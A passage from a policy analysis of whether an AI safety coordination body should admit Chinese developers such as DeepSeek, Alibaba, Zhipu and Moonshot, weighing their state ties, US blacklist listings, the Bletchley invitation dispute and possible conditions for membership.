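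Moonshot has the weakest documented ties to the state. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it owned about 36% of the company, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that share. Someone who accepts the Pentagon's view of Alibaba could therefore call Moonshot indirectly linked to the military. American agencies said in September that Beijing probably knew about distillation by Moonshot and others, which would show that the state tolerated the copying but not that it ordered it.

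### What the American lists show

The Entity List restricts exports to a company. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which Congress ordered in 2021, carries no formal sanctions. It restricts Pentagon contracts with the listed companies and, from 2027, purchases of their products through third parties (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

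| Company | Entity List | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A committee approved it in 2025, but the government held off | No reported listing |
| Alibaba | No reported listing of the parent company | Added on 8 June 2026; Alibaba is suing |
| Zhipu | Added in January 2025 | No reported listing |
| Moonshot | No reported listing | No reported listing |

The Trump administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). DeepSeek was also absent from a 23 November rule that added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The Commerce Department cited a risk that the seven would divert advanced chips, according to *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), but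 did not say that any had done so. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as an Alibaba subsidiary. Even if it is, the rule does not list Alibaba itself.

Neither list would make a good test for membership. According to Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, the Pentagon removed two Chinese memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, from its list in February 2026 and restored them in June, when the list grew from 134 names to 188.

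Some listings have also fared badly in court. In August 2026 an appeals court saw merit in the argument of DJI, a Chinese drone maker, that unclassified records did not show it had contributed to China's defence industry. Another court blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company. Alibaba won a narrower ruling on 26 October, which stopped the government from refusing Pentagon contracts to companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba. The court will decide separately whether to remove Alibaba from the list, according to Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026).

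A safety body that copied these lists would reject Alibaba and admit DeepSeek, even though American officials have accused DeepSeek of more direct military work than the Pentagon attributes to Alibaba in its published case.

### American developers' defence work

In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If military contracts make a company state-linked, all four qualify. American law can also force them to hand over data in secret, and the FBI's national security letters usually forbid recipients to disclose that they received one. Chinese applicants could fairly object to a ban on military contractors that applied only to them.

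The comparison fails when a company wants to refuse its government. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measure in March while the case continued, although an appeals court in Washington let a related order stand in April. The American government was evidently willing to punish a developer for refusing, but Anthropic could refuse publicly, sue and win at least one early ruling.

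No Chinese AI developer is known to have fought its own security services this way, though Alibaba has now sued the US defence department. When Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised Chinese financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, within two weeks.

### What membership is said to confer

Critics fear that a seat in a safety body would improve a Chinese company's reputation, help it sell abroad, and let it answer questions about surveillance or military work by pointing to its work on AI safety. Alibaba faced such questions in December 2020, when the New York Times and IPVM, a publication that covers video surveillance, reported that the company's cloud business had shown customers how software could pick out Uyghur faces. Alibaba said it had only tested the feature, and removed it.

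Official labels can affect a company's business. Tang reported that Alibaba told the court the Pentagon's designation was driving away backers in the United States. An analyst quoted by Dow Jones thought the designation might also deter American institutional investors and corporate partners while it stood. A favorable label, such as membership of a safety body, might likewise attract partners, but there is little evidence that membership has done so.

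The best evidence on market access comes from outside AI safety. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and the camera maker Dahua, were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt the agency's standards as policy, so a company that writes its own methods into them may find it easier to sell cameras there. A standard for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would give Alibaba no similar advantage in selling its Qwen models.

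Baidu, the Chinese search company, offers a closer precedent. In 2018 it became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit where companies and campaigners discuss responsible AI. It left in 2020, citing the cost. Its membership brought no obvious lasting benefit, and in June 2026 the Pentagon put Baidu on its list along with Alibaba.

Taking part has not protected other Chinese companies in Washington either. Alibaba and Tencent attended the Bletchley summit and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and the US government later put each of them on one of its two lists, though participation may have delayed the listings. This evidence is less relevant to governments in Africa or the Gulf, which buy Chinese technology and may pay more attention to a safety body's membership than to American blacklists.

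### The dispute over the Bletchley invitation

Shortly before the 2023 summit, former British prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool for state control and national security, and that nobody could expect it to keep its agreements. She wanted Britain to work on AI with its allies instead. The timing was also awkward because newspapers had revealed in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He denied the allegation, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025.

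Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the technology's leading nations. But the government kept China out of the second day's agreement on testing models, so the invitation gave China only partial membership.

Truss's prediction that China would break its word is hard to test because the Bletchley Declaration committed China to very little. The declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, set no limits and provided for no inspections or penalties. China did use the summit as a platform when Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, said there that countries of every size had equal rights to develop and use AI.

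China's later conduct supports neither side strongly. It attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In February 2025 it signed the declaration of the Paris summit, which Britain and the United States refused to sign. The invitation to Bletchley brought China no visible relief from the United States, which had tightened its chip controls two weeks before that summit and did so again in December 2024. The clearest benefit was inside China, where contact with foreign scientists helped make AI safety a respectable subject.

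### Beijing's appeal to excluded countries

Exclusion can also raise Beijing's standing. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, then accused them of building an "exclusive small circle" and argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. Despite its official source, the complaint appeals to other governments that Western groups leave out. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN resolution of July 2024 on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and dozens have joined its proposed world AI cooperation organisation.

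Inviting Chinese developers would not end this campaign. President Xi launched his Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for equal rights to develop AI, two weeks before his officials were invited guests at Bletchley. The governments Beijing is courting mainly want access for themselves. Brazil, for example, would gain little if the Frontier Model Forum admitted Zhipu. Western governments could answer the complaint more directly by including such countries in their own bodies, as the network of AI safety institutes did with Kenya.

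### Conditions for membership

A coordination body that is concerned about lending legitimacy to the developers it admits could set conditions for membership, which would be easier to defend if they applied to every member.

A requirement to publish safety test results would be the simplest condition to enforce. Anyone can see whether a company released results with a new model, so the body would not need inspectors in China. Membership would then give outsiders reliable evidence about how a company tests its models. Most Chinese developers would fail this condition today, but DeepSeek might pass if it keeps to its new release policy. The body would have to choose the tests itself, because members could otherwise publish only their favorable results.

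A ban on all military work would expel OpenAI and Google along with any Chinese military contractor. A narrower rule could forbid members to use what they learn through the body for military or intelligence purposes. That rule would treat OpenAI and Zhipu alike. But the body could rarely check compliance in either country, because much military work is secret and both countries' laws can stop a company from disclosing official demands. A member caught breaking the rule might still be embarrassed, but the rule would not make it safe to tell that member about an unrepaired flaw.

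Although developers of open-weight models could not promise that no army would use their models, they could promise not to build special versions for armed forces or send engineers to help them. Public procurement records would expose some breaches of that promise. American officials say such records have revealed such work by DeepSeek.

The body could also state that membership is not an endorsement and forbid members to cite their membership in sales material, in lobbying or in court. Breaches would be easy to spot, because advertising has to be public to work. This would address the worry about reputation with fewer drawbacks than exclusion, although it could not stop journalists or state media from drawing their own conclusions.

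Breaking any of these conditions needs to carry a penalty, most obviously suspension. The Frontier Model Forum's board consists of its members' representatives, who would gain from removing a Chinese competitor and might hesitate to punish each other, so an outside panel would be more credible. The Seoul commitments had neither a panel nor a penalty, and the companies that missed the deadline for publishing a framework faced no formal consequence.

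A member can also be suspended for reasons unrelated to its conduct. In September 2019 FIRST, a global association of security teams that warn each other about attacks, suspended Huawei because of American export rules, without accusing it of breaking the association's own rules. If the US government put DeepSeek on the Entity List after DeepSeek had joined a safety body, American members' lawyers might demand its suspension, however well DeepSeek had behaved. A Chinese company that expected this would have less reason to accept demanding conditions for joining. The body could reduce the risk by limiting Chinese members to work it intends to publish, which American export rules mostly exempt.
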